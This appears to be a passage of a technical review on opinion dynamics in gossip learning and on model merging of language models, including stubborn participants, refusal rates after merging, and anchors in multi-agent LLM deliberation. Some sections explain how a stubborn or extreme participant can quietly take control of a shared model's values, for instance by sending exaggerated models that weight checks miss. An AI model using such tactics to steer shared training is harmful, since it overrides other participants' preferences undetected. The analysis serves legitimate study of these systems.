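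Giving more weight to one's own model raises a participant's influence in pure averaging, but not when some participants never give way. It only makes the random walk stay in place more often before it moves on, and this doesn't change which stubborn participant it reaches first. Even if Ben gave his own model a weight of 90% and split the rest equally, he would still end at 0.5.

Growing more reluctant to change over time also doesn't preserve the effect of people's starting values, unless the reluctance grows quickly. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) proves this for a model of social media in which people give less and less weight to new posts. If those weights add up to infinity, the expected resting values depend only on who is stubborn and on who hears from whom, and how often. Weights that shrink like $1/t$ add up to infinity,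 but weights that shrink like $1/t^2$ do not, so in that case people's starting values can keep some effect.

### What placement does

If Ana and Chen are stubborn, changing the seating order can move Ben's result from one end of the hull to the other. He ends at 0.5 when he sits in the middle and at 0.9 when Chen does. When Ana sits in the middle, he ends at 0.1, because Chen's model can reach him only through Ana's, which never changes. Under equal averaging without stubborn participants, reseating the three changed the result by only about 0.1.

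*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) gives several larger examples in which people weight all their neighbours equally. On a line with stubborn participants at both ends, values change in equal steps from one end to the other, so three people between Ana and Chen would end at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In a star with a stubborn hub, all the ordinary participants end at the hub's value, even if one of the outer participants is also stubborn. If the hub is ordinary and two outer participants are stubborn, everyone else ends halfway between those two.

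They also look at two tightly knit groups joined by one link. Suppose each group has six members who all exchange models with one another, including one stubborn member, at 0.1 in the first group and 0.9 in the second. If neither stubborn member is on the link, the two people who are on it end at 0.26 and 0.74, and the other ordinary members end at 0.18 in the first group and 0.82 in the second. With 50 members in each group, most would end within 0.02 of their own group's stubborn member. Two groups of hospitals that started with the same mix of views could therefore end up with opposite policies because of one member each. Baumann and colleagues find the same tendency in simulated networks, where division into communities increases the spread of final opinions and shortcuts between distant participants reduce it.

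Hunter and Zaman ask how someone who wanted to move a population's average opinion should place stubborn accounts, given a limit on how many people the accounts can reach. Each additional target adds less to the shift when there are already many. Because of this, adding targets one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most, is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible shift. In Twitter networks with tens of thousands of users, they found that a small number of stubborn accounts could noticeably move the average, and that this method outperformed several common alternatives.

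If only one participant is stubborn, everyone else eventually adopts that participant's values, so the participant's place in the network affects only how fast this happens. Ghaderi and Srikant suggest that well-connected participants spread their values fastest, but offer this as a heuristic that still needs proof.

### Random messages and permanent fluctuation

When participants exchange messages at random times, their models may never settle. Suppose Ben hears from Ana or Chen at random, with equal probability, and moves his model halfway towards the sender's each time. If his latest message came from Chen, his model is in the upper half of the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and if it came from Ana, it is in the lower half. The message before that narrows its position to a quarter of the range, and so on. In the long run, his model is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so there is only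 one chance in eight that it is within 0.05 of 0.5.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this is typical. If an ordinary participant hears from stubborn participants with different values, directly or through others, their opinion fluctuates forever and never permanently agrees with anyone else's. But the probability of finding the opinion in each part of the range does settle. The opinion's average over time also settles, at the value that the random-walk formula gives, which is 0.5 for Ben.

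In the broadcast gossip described earlier, chance affects the value the group agrees on, but the models stop changing once it agrees. With two opposed stubborn participants, Ben's model keeps changing, so the one he deploys depends on when he stops. If he moves only a tenth of the way towards each sender, the standard deviation falls from 0.23 to 0.09. He could also deploy the average of all his past models instead of the latest one, or give the $t$-th message a weight of $1/t$, which makes his model the average of everything he has heard. Each of these brings him closer to 0.5, but none gives his own starting value any lasting weight.

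### When most people have the same expected value

The examples with lines and separate groups leave people with very different values. Acemoglu and colleagues also give a condition under which most people have nearly the same expected value. It depends on two quantities:

- The mixing time $\tau$ is the number of steps that a random walk needs before its starting point has little effect on where it is likely to be.
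- The stubborn share $\pi$ is the fraction of all the links' ends that belong to stubborn participants.

Write $q = \tau\pi$ for their product. If everyone has the same number of links, the fraction of people whose expected value is more than $\varepsilon$ times the stubborn participants' range away from a common value is at most

$$\frac{q\,\big(2 + \ln(1/q)\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

When $q$ is small, a random walk usually moves around the network for so long before reaching a stubborn participant that its starting point no longer matters. The chance that it reaches a given stubborn participant first is therefore about the same wherever it starts. Acemoglu and colleagues call such a network "highly fluid".

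For example, suppose 100,000 participants have equally many links, two of them are stubborn, with values fixed at 0.1 and 0.9, and the mixing time is 20 steps. Then $q$ is 0.0004, and at most 4% of people have an expected value more than 0.08 from the common one. The common value doesn't depend on the views of the other 99,998 people, and it is 0.5 if the two stubborn participants are equally well placed.

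The condition holds in several standard models of random networks, including some with highly connected hubs, as long as the stubborn participants have few enough of the links. It fails for the two groups joined by a single link, where the mixing time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of participants.

This result has two limits. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that equal expected values are not a consensus, because people's values may still fluctuate almost independently. The result also describes the very long run. A random walk typically needs tens of thousands of steps to reach one of two stubborn participants among 100,000, and the group needs about as many rounds of mixing to lose its starting values.

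### Partial stubbornness

Many participants are neither fully stubborn nor fully open to influence. The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives each person a stubbornness $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and pulls them back towards a fixed value $v_i$ in every round:

$$x(t+1) = (I-G)\,W\,x(t) + G\,v$$

$G$ is a table with the $g_i$ on its diagonal. Someone with $g_i = 0$ only averages, someone with $g_i = 1$ never moves, and anyone in between is an anchored participant. Baumann and colleagues note that experiments with small and medium-sized groups of people support the model. If every participant can influence every other through the links in $W$, and at least one $g_i$ is above zero, the values converge to

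$$x(\infty) = \big(I - (I-G)W\big)^{-1} G\,v$$

The random walk still works if, at each participant it visits, it stops with probability $g_i$ and otherwise moves on. The weight of Chen's value in Ana's final model is the chance that a walk starting at Ana stops at Chen.

Continued training has the same resting points as this model if each participant's stubbornness is $g_i = \eta a_i/(1+\eta a_i)$, where $\eta a_i$ is the learning step multiplied by the curvature of the participant's loss. For example, an $\eta a$ of 0.1 corresponds to a stubbornness of 1/11. The weights in the earlier table for continued training, such as the 23% weight of Chen's value in Ana's model, are therefore also the probabilities that a walk stops at each participant.

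Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics*, study what happens when people differ in stubbornness. Their results imply that if any two neighbours give each other equal weight, then

$$\sum_i k_i\,x_i(\infty) = \sum_i k_i\,v_i, \qquad k_i = \frac{g_i}{1-g_i}$$

for all $g_i$ below 1. So if Chen is the only participant with any stubbornness at all, Chen must end at exactly 0.9, and everyone else ends there too. Even very weak stubbornness is enough.

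In gossip learning, participants may stop training at different times. If Ana and Ben finish training but keep mixing, while Chen continues to train with $\eta a = 0.1$, all three models go to 0.9, even though Chen uses the agreed mixing weights and moves towards the others in every round. The group's distance from 0.9 halves about every 24 rounds, so Ana and Ben would have time to notice, but they might well think the group was still converging normally.

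### Why small learning steps favour the stubborn

Suppose now that Ana and Ben keep training on their own preferences and Chen is fully stubborn at 0.9. Their models come to rest at these values, depending on the learning step:

| $\eta a$ | Ana and Ben if Chen also trains and mixes | Ana and Ben if Chen is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 and 0.35 | 0.30 and 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 and 0.38 | 0.52 and 0.64 |
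| 0.01 | 0.39 and 0.40 | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.89 and 0.90 |

Shrinking the step is the usual way to get convergence. If Chen takes part normally, all three then converge to the mean, but if Chen is stubborn, Ana and Ben converge to Chen's value.

To see why, add up the changes to Ana's and Ben's models in one round. The exchange between the two of them cancels, because what one gains the other loses. At rest, their learning steps must therefore balance the pull from Chen:

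$$\eta a\,\big[(\theta_A - 0.1) + (\theta_B - 0.2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.9 - \theta_B)$$

The left-hand side shrinks with the learning step, but Ben's link to Chen keeps its weight of one third, so the two sides can balance only if Ben gets closer to 0.9. When Chen also trains and mixes, mixing doesn't move the group's mean, and even tiny learning steps determine where it goes.

With a smaller step, the random walk is less likely to stop at Ana or Ben on any visit, but it always stops when it reaches Chen. At $\eta a = 0.1$, Chen's value makes up 50% of Ana's model and 65% of Ben's. At $\eta a = 0.01$, it makes up 92% of Ana's and 94% of Ben's.

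Smaller steps don't slow Chen's influence on Ana and Ben either. With $\eta a = 0.01$, Ana and Ben halve their distance from 0.84 and 0.86 about every 5 rounds, compared with 69 rounds for the group's mean when all three take part normally.

In larger groups, the number of participants matters too. In a complete network of $n$ participants under equal averaging, with one stubborn participant and equal curvature for the rest, the weight of the stubborn value in the others' average model is

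$$\frac{1}{1 + n\,\eta a}$$

For a group of 1,000, this is 1% at $\eta a = 0.1$, 9% at 0.01, 50% at 0.001 and 91% at 0.0001. A large group that trains with a fixed, moderate step is therefore quite safe from a single stubborn participant, although even 1% is ten times an equal share. The danger grows as the step shrinks, and developers of language models usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run.

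Participants could prevent a stubborn participant from gaining control by shrinking the weights on one another's models in step with the learning rate, which leaves the resting points unchanged. But then they would also keep their disagreements. They can agree only if mixing outweighs their own preferences, and this also gives a stubborn participant control.

### Extreme models and the preference loss

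These calculations use squared distance, which pulls participants back harder the further they are from their own values. The preference loss behind DPO has a bounded pull, which limits each participant who trains normally to roughly one vote. A stubborn participant's influence isn't limited this way, because it comes through mixing.

Suppose that in the same complete network of 1,000, 999 participants are indifferent between a refusal and an answer, so their ideal score difference is 0, and they train on the preference loss with a learning step of 0.1. If the stubborn model has a score difference of 20 in favour of refusing, the others settle at about 0.8, which gives the refusal a 69% chance of winning. If its score difference is 100, the others settle at about 50 and practically always favour the refusal. Their own training can move them back by at most 0.05 per round, and the stubborn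 model pulls them by more than that until their score difference is within 50 of its own.

The outcome is still in the convex hull, but only because the stubborn model stretched the hull. A participant who wants more influence can therefore send a more extreme model than the one they actually want, which a rule that checks only the mixing weights would not detect. (Filtering out such models without also silencing honest dissenters is a separate problem.)

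### Discussion, voting and hardened positions

People can also become stubborn in response to a result they dislike. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models a group that alternates between discussion and voting. Each discussion follows the Friedkin–Johnsen model until opinions settle, and the median opinion is the result of the vote. People whose opinions are within a set distance of the median (the acceptance threshold) are willing to compromise in the next discussion, while everyone else refuses to move. Each new discussion starts from the opinions at the end of the last one, and people can switch between compromising and refusing after every vote.

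Wang and colleagues prove that opinions always converge if everyone can influence everyone else and the network doesn't change. The group is certain to agree if the acceptance threshold is at least half the distance between the lowest and highest starting opinions. No lower threshold guarantees agreement. If half the group starts at 0, the other half at 1, and the threshold is below 0.5, everyone is too far from the median of 0.5 to ever move.

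A group can reach agreement without the majority getting its way. In one example, five people all weight one another equally. One starts at 1 and the other four at 0, and people who compromise have a stubbornness of 0.1. The group agrees on 1/5 if everyone always compromises, but on 5/7 with voting. The dissenter starts far from the median of 0, so they don't move in the first discussion, and the other four move up to 0.64. The others are then close enough that the dissenter accepts the vote, and all five settle at their new mean of 5/7.

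This requires an acceptance threshold of at least 0.36. With a threshold between 0.13 and 0.36, the dissenter holds out for another discussion and the group ends at about 0.90, so the dissenter gains more when people tolerate less disagreement.

The same thing happens to Ana, Ben and Chen on their line. They use Metropolis weights, a threshold of 0.4 and a stubbornness of 0.1 for anyone who compromises. Chen starts too far from the median of 0.2 and refuses to move. In the first discussion, Ana moves to 0.49 and Ben to 0.63. Chen then accepts the vote, and the group settles at 0.67 instead of 0.4.

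Wang and colleagues assume this reaction to voting and do not test it on people. Real dissenters might give in after losing a vote, or leave the group. But gossip learning makes the assumed behavior easy, because a hospital that dislikes the current shared model can stop accepting updates while still sending its own.

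## Can averaged neural networks behave unlike any participant's model?

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chen, a single number is both the model's only parameter and the rate at which it refuses. With neural networks, participants average the parameters, but the participants' values show in the network's behaviour, such as its probability of refusing a particular request. Gossip averaging keeps the parameters in the convex hull of the participants' parameters. If behaviour were a linear function of the parameters, it would also stay in the convex hull of the participants' behaviours. But a network multiplies parameters from different layers together and applies nonlinear functions in between, so its behaviour isn't guaranteed to stay in that hull.

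### Two models that agree

The smallest example needs one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, written $[z]_+$. The output is a weighted sum of the two units. Suppose Ana and Ben have these networks:

$$f_A(x) = 1\cdot[1\cdot x]_+ + (-1)\cdot[-1\cdot x]_+$$
$$f_B(x) = (-1)\cdot[-1\cdot x]_+ + 1\cdot[1\cdot x]_+$$

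Both networks compute $f(x) = x$, because one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. They differ only in the order of the units. But gossip averages parameters position by position, and each of the four weights is 1 in one network and −1 in the other. All four averages are 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

If $x$ measures how dangerous a request is, and a model refuses when its output is above 0.5, Ana's and Ben's models agree about every request, but their average never refuses any. Training the averaged model further doesn't help, because every gradient is zero at its weights. If Chen's units are in the same order as Ana's and all three have equal influence, the averaged network computes $x/9$, which is still far from the function that all three models compute.

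Real networks have thousands of hidden units per layer, and networks that people train independently rarely have them in the same order. Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\ \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

The loss barrier is the worst loss on the straight line between two models, minus the two models' average loss. When it is near zero, the models are linearly mode connected. In the example the barrier is large, but reordering Ben's units to match Ana's removes it. *BUMP* credits Ainsworth and colleagues with doing this for real networks in 2023. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can also be rearranged in other ways without changing what they compute, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for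 Transformers* (2025) uses these rearrangements to lower the barrier further.

### Averaging adapters

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) have a similar problem. The model uses the product $BA$ of an adapter's two thin tables, but gossip normally averages $B$ and $A$ separately. If each table is a single number, Ana might have $B = A = 1$ and Ben $B = A = -1$. Both of their products are 1, but $B$ and $A$ each average to 0, so the product of the averages is 0. In general, the size of the error is the covariance of the two tables across participants, as it was for the three judges' averages. A covariance multiplies two differences, so halving the distance between participants' adapters cuts the error to a quarter.

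*DeCAF* (Saadati, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this error "model consensus interference". In its method, neighbours still send each other only the thin tables. Each participant multiplies the two tables in each pair it receives and averages the products. It then splits the average back into two thin tables with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps the strongest patterns and discards the rest.

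Truncation may discard somebody's preferences. Suppose an adapter has room for only one pattern, Ana and Ben have learned the same one, and Chen has learned an unrelated one of equal strength. The average contains two thirds of Ana and Ben's pattern and one third of Chen's. Truncation keeps Ana and Ben's pattern and drops Chen's entirely, although Chen has an influence weight of one third. Larger adapters avoid this but require sending more data.

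Participants can also share one fixed table $A$ and train only $B$, so that averaging $B$ averages the product exactly. Saadati and colleagues note that this reduces traffic but may reduce performance. *ADF-LoRA* (2025) instead alternates between the two tables. Saadati and colleagues also prove that the difference between averaging the products and averaging the tables separately fades as training continues, which helps explain why averaging the tables separately often works.

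### Why a common start helps

Language-model developers routinely average models without reordering anything, and it usually works because the models began as copies of one pretrained model. Their hidden units are still in roughly the same order. They are also close together, and over short distances a smooth function is nearly linear. If $f(\theta)$ is a score that the model computes, such as its log-odds of refusing a request, then

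$$f(\bar\theta) - \sum_i w_i f(\theta_i) \approx -\tfrac12 \sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which records how quickly the slopes change. The error grows with the square of the distance between the models. Gossip averaging should therefore be safer than a single merge after long separate training, because participants who mix every round never move far apart.

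Model soups made this kind of averaging popular. Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model can produce a more accurate and robust one (cited in Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, 2026). Rewarded soups extended the idea to preferences in 2023. A developer trains one copy of a model on each reward, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and chooses a compromise by adjusting how much each copy counts in the average. *Bone Soups* (2025) shows that the averaged model may not be close to the best compromise for the combined reward, much as averaging separately trained scores can differ from training on pooled data.

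Averaging can fail even when models start from the same parameters. In *LEMUR* (2026), two policies for a simulated running robot started from the same parameters and learned from teachers who weighted two goals 60:40 and 40:60. Although the teachers nearly agreed, every average of the two policies performed poorly. The policies probably had too much left to learn after they separated, unlike copies of a pretrained language model. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between language-model adapters grows with training but stays moderate even at five times the usual length. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a sharp barrier between a DPO adapter and another adapter for the same model, although its measure penalises the DPO model for writing longer solutions.

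Even if scores were exactly linear in the parameters, probabilities could still leave the hull. Suppose Ana's model answers a request 59% of the time, hedges 40% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, while Chen's refuses 59%, hedges 40% and answers 1%. A language model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Averaging the scores therefore multiplies the two probabilities of each response, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1:

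$$\frac{\sqrt{0.40\times0.40}}{\sqrt{0.59\times0.01}+\sqrt{0.40\times0.40}+\sqrt{0.01\times0.59}} \approx 0.72$$

The averaged model hedges 72% of the time, although neither of the two models it combines hedges more than 40%. Picking one of the two at random to answer each request would keep the rate no higher than 40%, but someone would have to store both models.

### What happens to preferences in a merge

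Most recent evidence comes from merging models once, after separate training. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model to refuse jailbreaks and another to grade how harmful a prompt is on a four-level scale. They then averaged the two with equal weights:

| Behaviour | Refusal model | Grading model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreaks | 88.0% | 0.8% | 81.1% |
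| Grades harm correctly | 0.8% | 77.0% | 12.7% |
| Does not refuse harmless requests | 73.8% | 100% | 81.0% |

Each score is between those of the two original models, but the average keeps about 92% of the refusal model's advantage at refusing and only 16% of the grading model's advantage at grading. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes. Refusal training used about 29 times as much data as grading training and moved the parameters four to five times as far in each layer. Participants whose models count equally in the average can therefore have very unequal influence over its behaviour. When the researchers cut the refusal data to match the grading data, the average refused only 58.8% of jailbreaks, but its grading did not recover, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation.

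In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested adapters trained on bad medical or financial advice, which also made models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. To control for size, they mixed each with a harmless adapter scaled so that its changes were equally large. An equal mix kept about 1% of the broad misbehaviour, rather than the half its weight might suggest. When they mixed the medical and financial adapters with each other, at least 92% survived, because both adapters caused it. So averaging can preserve almost all of a trait that participants share, yet remove almost all of one that only a single participant has, even at a weight of one half.

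Merging also weakens different traits of the same adapter at different rates. With 40% of the weight on the harmless adapter, the merged model kept 10% of a medical adapter's broad misbehaviour but 37% of its bad medical advice. A hospital that tested the merged model only with general questions could miss the remaining harm. Merging can also weaken the effects of safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed tuned models with their untuned originals, and the mixed models' scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the level of the originals.

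Other behaviour follows the weights closely. In *MapReduce LoRA* (2025), giving a second adapter 40% of the weight in an image generator removed about 40% of the first adapter's improvement to an automatic score of how much people like the images. But *Assembly of Experts* (2025), which merged two large DeepSeek models, found that general ability changed gradually while written-out reasoning appeared suddenly near equal weights. If refusal also changes suddenly, a small change in Chen's influence could switch a policy on or off.

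Plain averages usually score between the models that go into them, as *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) also found. But the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intermediate mixes often beat both original models on overall preference scores, so falling outside the range of the participants' models can be an improvement.

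Merging can also make a model much worse. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) used DPO to train four adapters, for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, and merged them with a rule that keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts in their direction. Before further training, the merged model won 0.3% of comparisons on a test of instruction-following, compared with 29.8% for the untuned model, and its outputs differed sharply from those of all four adapters. A plain average of the same adapters won 31.2%. Kim and Lee's rule weights the adapters differently at each parameter, so the merged model can fall outside even the parameter hull. Ordinary DPO after the merge repaired most of the damage, which suggests that the training steps in gossip learning may also correct some of the errors that averaging introduces.

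### Has anyone measured values after gossip averaging?

These experiments mostly measure skills, safety or the quality of answers. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) comes closer to measuring what a model expresses. The researchers fine-tuned models to be high or low on five personality traits and added the resulting parameter changes to the original model in different amounts. They then interviewed the merged models with a standard personality questionnaire, and another language model scored the answers. When they added one trait at a time, the correlation between the amount added and the score was above 0.9. With all five traits at once, it fell to about 0.58, and randomly dropping some of the changes raised it only to 0.65. Gossip averaging would have to combine many more than five traits.

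Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the changes. They write that subtracting a "low" trait raised the corresponding score, but in their results the score fell for all five traits. For example, subtracting either the "high" or the "low" version of neuroticism made the model less neurotic. They suggest that the changes for different traits share a common conversational component, so one person's parameter change cannot be taken to reflect only that person's values.

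*APPA* (2026) measures how well a shared model matches the opinions of different groups, which is close to the right test for gossip. It found that averaging the groups' rewards systematically serves the worst-off groups poorly, and that giving these groups more weight improved their alignment by up to 28%. But it used a server and combined rewards instead of parameters.

No published experiment appears to have measured expressed values after gossip averaging. Saadati and colleagues tested their method on vision and language tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested decentralized DPO but did not compare the result with each participant's own preferences. They write that no benchmarks for distributed alignment exist, and propose reporting results for each participant, including the worst-served one.

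In a simple, direct test, researchers could put the same few hundred requests to every participant's model before and after mixing, and record how often it refuses each one. They could then check whether the new refusal rates are a weighted average of the old ones, with the same weights for every request, as the hull test requires.

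## Do language models that exchange arguments stay within their starting views?

When participants' models exchange arguments instead of parameters, nobody sets the weights, so nothing guarantees that the result stays in the convex hull of the starting views. Ana's model at 0.1 and Ben's at 0.2 could read each other's arguments and both end up at 0.4. In what follows, an agent is one running copy of a language model in a discussion.​

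### One exchange at a time

The most direct test is to measure a single update. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) gave eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters claims such as the myth that goldfish remember things for only three seconds. The chat history made it look as if the model had already stated its confidence in the claim. A message then reported another participant's confidence, and the model gave a new figure.

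There were 45 claims: 15 true, 15 false but widely believed, and 15 unsettled. Dhayalkar combined them with seven starting positions between 5% and 95%, the same seven positions for the peer, and four wordings of the peer's message. With control runs in which the model simply had to reconsider, this came to 73,080 measurements. An agent that averages would always land between its own position and the peer's. These models often didn't:

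| Model | Outside the range | Outside the range and against the model's own drift | Away from the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

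The third column counts only escapes in the direction opposite to the model's drift when it reconsidered without a peer. This excludes most escapes, so much of the effect may be models changing their answers because they were asked again. In one exchange in seven, the peer stated the same position as the model. The hull is then a single point, so even a small change counts as an escape.

Dhayalkar describes the updates in the last column as repulsion. No mixing matrix can produce them, because they would need a negative weight. But drift could also explain many of them. If a model at 0.5 drifts to 0.3 regardless of what it reads, it moves away from a peer at 0.8 without reacting to that peer.

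The drift adds up over a discussion, even if other agents' views don't cause it. Dhayalkar also ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds each. Depending on the model, the gap between the two most extreme agents widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, which never happens when agents only average their views. On false claims, groups ended with an average confidence of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B.

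To study larger groups, Dhayalkar fitted an update rule to each model's measurements and simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. If the agents averaged their estimates, raising the group's starting mean by 0.1 would raise its final mean by 0.1. That increase made almost no difference for the two smallest Qwen models and Llama, and it raised the final mean by only 0.02 to 0.05 for four others. The wording of the messages had a large effect, with simulated groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents ending at 0.76 on average when peers stated their estimates neutrally and at 0.48 when peers sounded certain.

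### Hidden anchors

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, propose an explanation for why agents leave the hull. Each agent moves partly towards its neighbour's opinion and partly towards a fixed opinion of its own, which they call an anchor:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\,\big(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\big) + \beta_i\,\big(b_i - x_i(t)\big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the neighbour's opinion, $b_i$ is the anchor, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ set how strongly each pulls on the agent. This is essentially the Friedkin–Johnsen model if the anchor is the agent's starting opinion, but an anchor elsewhere can pull the agent outside the hull of the starting opinions.

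The equation has the same form as the one for continued training, which pulls Ana's model towards her value of 0.1 wherever the model starts. In that case the anchor was Ana's own value, but a language model's anchor presumably comes from its developer's training. If all the agents have the same anchor, they end up there regardless of their starting opinions. With $\beta = 0.34$, roughly what Pokharel and Dantu estimate, the group's mean moves seven eighths of the way to the anchor in five rounds.

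In the experiment, three agents, all copies of the same model, diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, choosing among 42 diseases and giving probabilities for their top five. Over five rounds, each agent read one other agent's previous answer and revised its own. The experiment tested three models on ten cases, three times each, for a total of 90 runs. A run counted as an escape if any agent's probability for the correct disease later rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting probability.

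| Model | Runs that escaped | Fit on unseen runs, with hidden anchor | Best fit on unseen runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | −0.94 | 0.13 |

A fit of 1 means the equation predicts every change in opinion exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average change. The hidden anchor clearly improves predictions only for Llama, and it makes them much worse for gpt-oss. The estimated strength of the pull is about the same in all three models, but Llama's anchors are much further from the starting opinions.

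Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the positive result rests on one model, and that they inferred the anchor from the answers without finding it inside the network. For individual agents, the confidence interval for the pull included zero in 46% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. The escapes also don't make the group more accurate, since Llama reached the correct diagnosis least often (43% of runs, against 57% for each of the others).

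The differences between models also depend on the margin. With a margin of only 0.02, about 75% of each model's runs escape. Chance could produce this rate, because each run compares 15 later answers with only three starting ones. If all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be among the later 15 in 83% of runs. The small escapes are therefore weak evidence of any effect. Llama's escapes are larger, with an average overshoot of 0.22, but the discussion may not have caused them, because there was no control in which agents reconsidered alone.

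### Why some studies find averaging

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. Five agents spent 20 rounds discussing what kind of person "Noah" is, and a separate program scored how positive each message was. The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models both closely fitted the scores of DeepSeek V3 agents. The fit was worst for Mistral Large.

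Several features of this experiment favour a finding of averaging. Noah is fictional, so the models had no opinion of him from training. The prompt told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions. The starting views ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, which left little room outside their hull. To fit the averaging rule, He and colleagues estimated 20 free weights from about 95 changes in opinion, and they did not test the result on unseen discussions. If the agents agree early on, their scores hardly change afterwards, and almost any averaging rule will fit.

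Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested their equations on unseen runs. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 to simulate networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which includes a pull towards each agent's starting opinion, barely improved on the DeGroot model. Adding a pull towards one opinion, the same for every agent, cut the error in the predicted group mean by up to 88%.

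Their estimates imply where such a group would settle. Let $\lambda_0$ be the weight of an agent's starting opinion in each round, and $\lambda_b$ the weight of the shared opinion $b$. At rest, every agent's opinion is

$$\frac{\lambda_b}{\lambda_0+\lambda_b}\,b \;+\; \frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_0+\lambda_b}\,\big(\text{a weighted average of the starting opinions}\big)$$

This holds in any network. Across the nine combinations of model and topic, the starting opinions had a combined weight of 0% to 12%, although the prompts kept reminding agents of their starting stance. For several combinations, the best predictions came from a version in which agents ignored one another altogether. Probine and colleagues caution that the shared opinion may partly reflect the prompts or the way they scored messages, so it is not necessarily a fixed trait of the model.

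*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) also reports Friedkin–Johnsen behaviour, but that behaviour was built into the program, which stores each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model turns the number into a comment, a second model call estimates how strongly the comment supports each side, and a fixed formula updates the listeners' beliefs. When the group included some stubborn agents, final beliefs closely matched the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction.

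Akbar and colleagues made all 20 agents easy to persuade, which should lead the group to agree near its starting mean of 0.50. The group ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The update rule was the same each time, but the models wrote or read the comments with a slant, which accumulated as agents passed their beliefs on. Putting values into words can therefore move a group far from its mean even when the rule for combining them is sound.

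The anchor equation can reconcile much of the conflict between these results. Agents with no pull towards an anchor average their opinions. If each agent's anchor is its own starting opinion, they follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If training has given all the agents the same anchor, they drift towards it, and they leave the hull of their starting opinions if the anchor lies outside it. The models have hardly any anchor for a fictional person, but probably have a strong one for familiar myths and vaccines.

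The choice of measure also matters, because Dhayalkar found that averaging predicts single steps reasonably well but can mispredict where the group ends up. For example, groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents became less confident in a false claim when averaging predicted they would become more confident. Studies can therefore disagree about averaging because some score each step and others score the end point. This explanation is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied the topic, prompt and measure one at a time.

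### Does the network matter?

In Dhayalkar's groups of 12, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In the simulations, network connectivity explained none of the differences in the final mean.

This is good evidence that the choice of language model matters more than the network, but weaker evidence against the averaging model. That model also predicts that the network won't affect the final mean unless well-connected participants hold different views from everyone else, and nothing in the design suggests that they did. A better test would put the most confident agents at the centre of a star network and then at its edge. The finding that a group's starting mean hardly affects its final mean is stronger evidence against the averaging model.

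Probine and colleagues tested whether giving every link its own influence weight predicted behaviour better than using one weight for all neighbours. The extra weights brought little or no improvement on unseen runs. A model's behaviour therefore seems to carry over from one network to another, though an agent's position may still have an effect.

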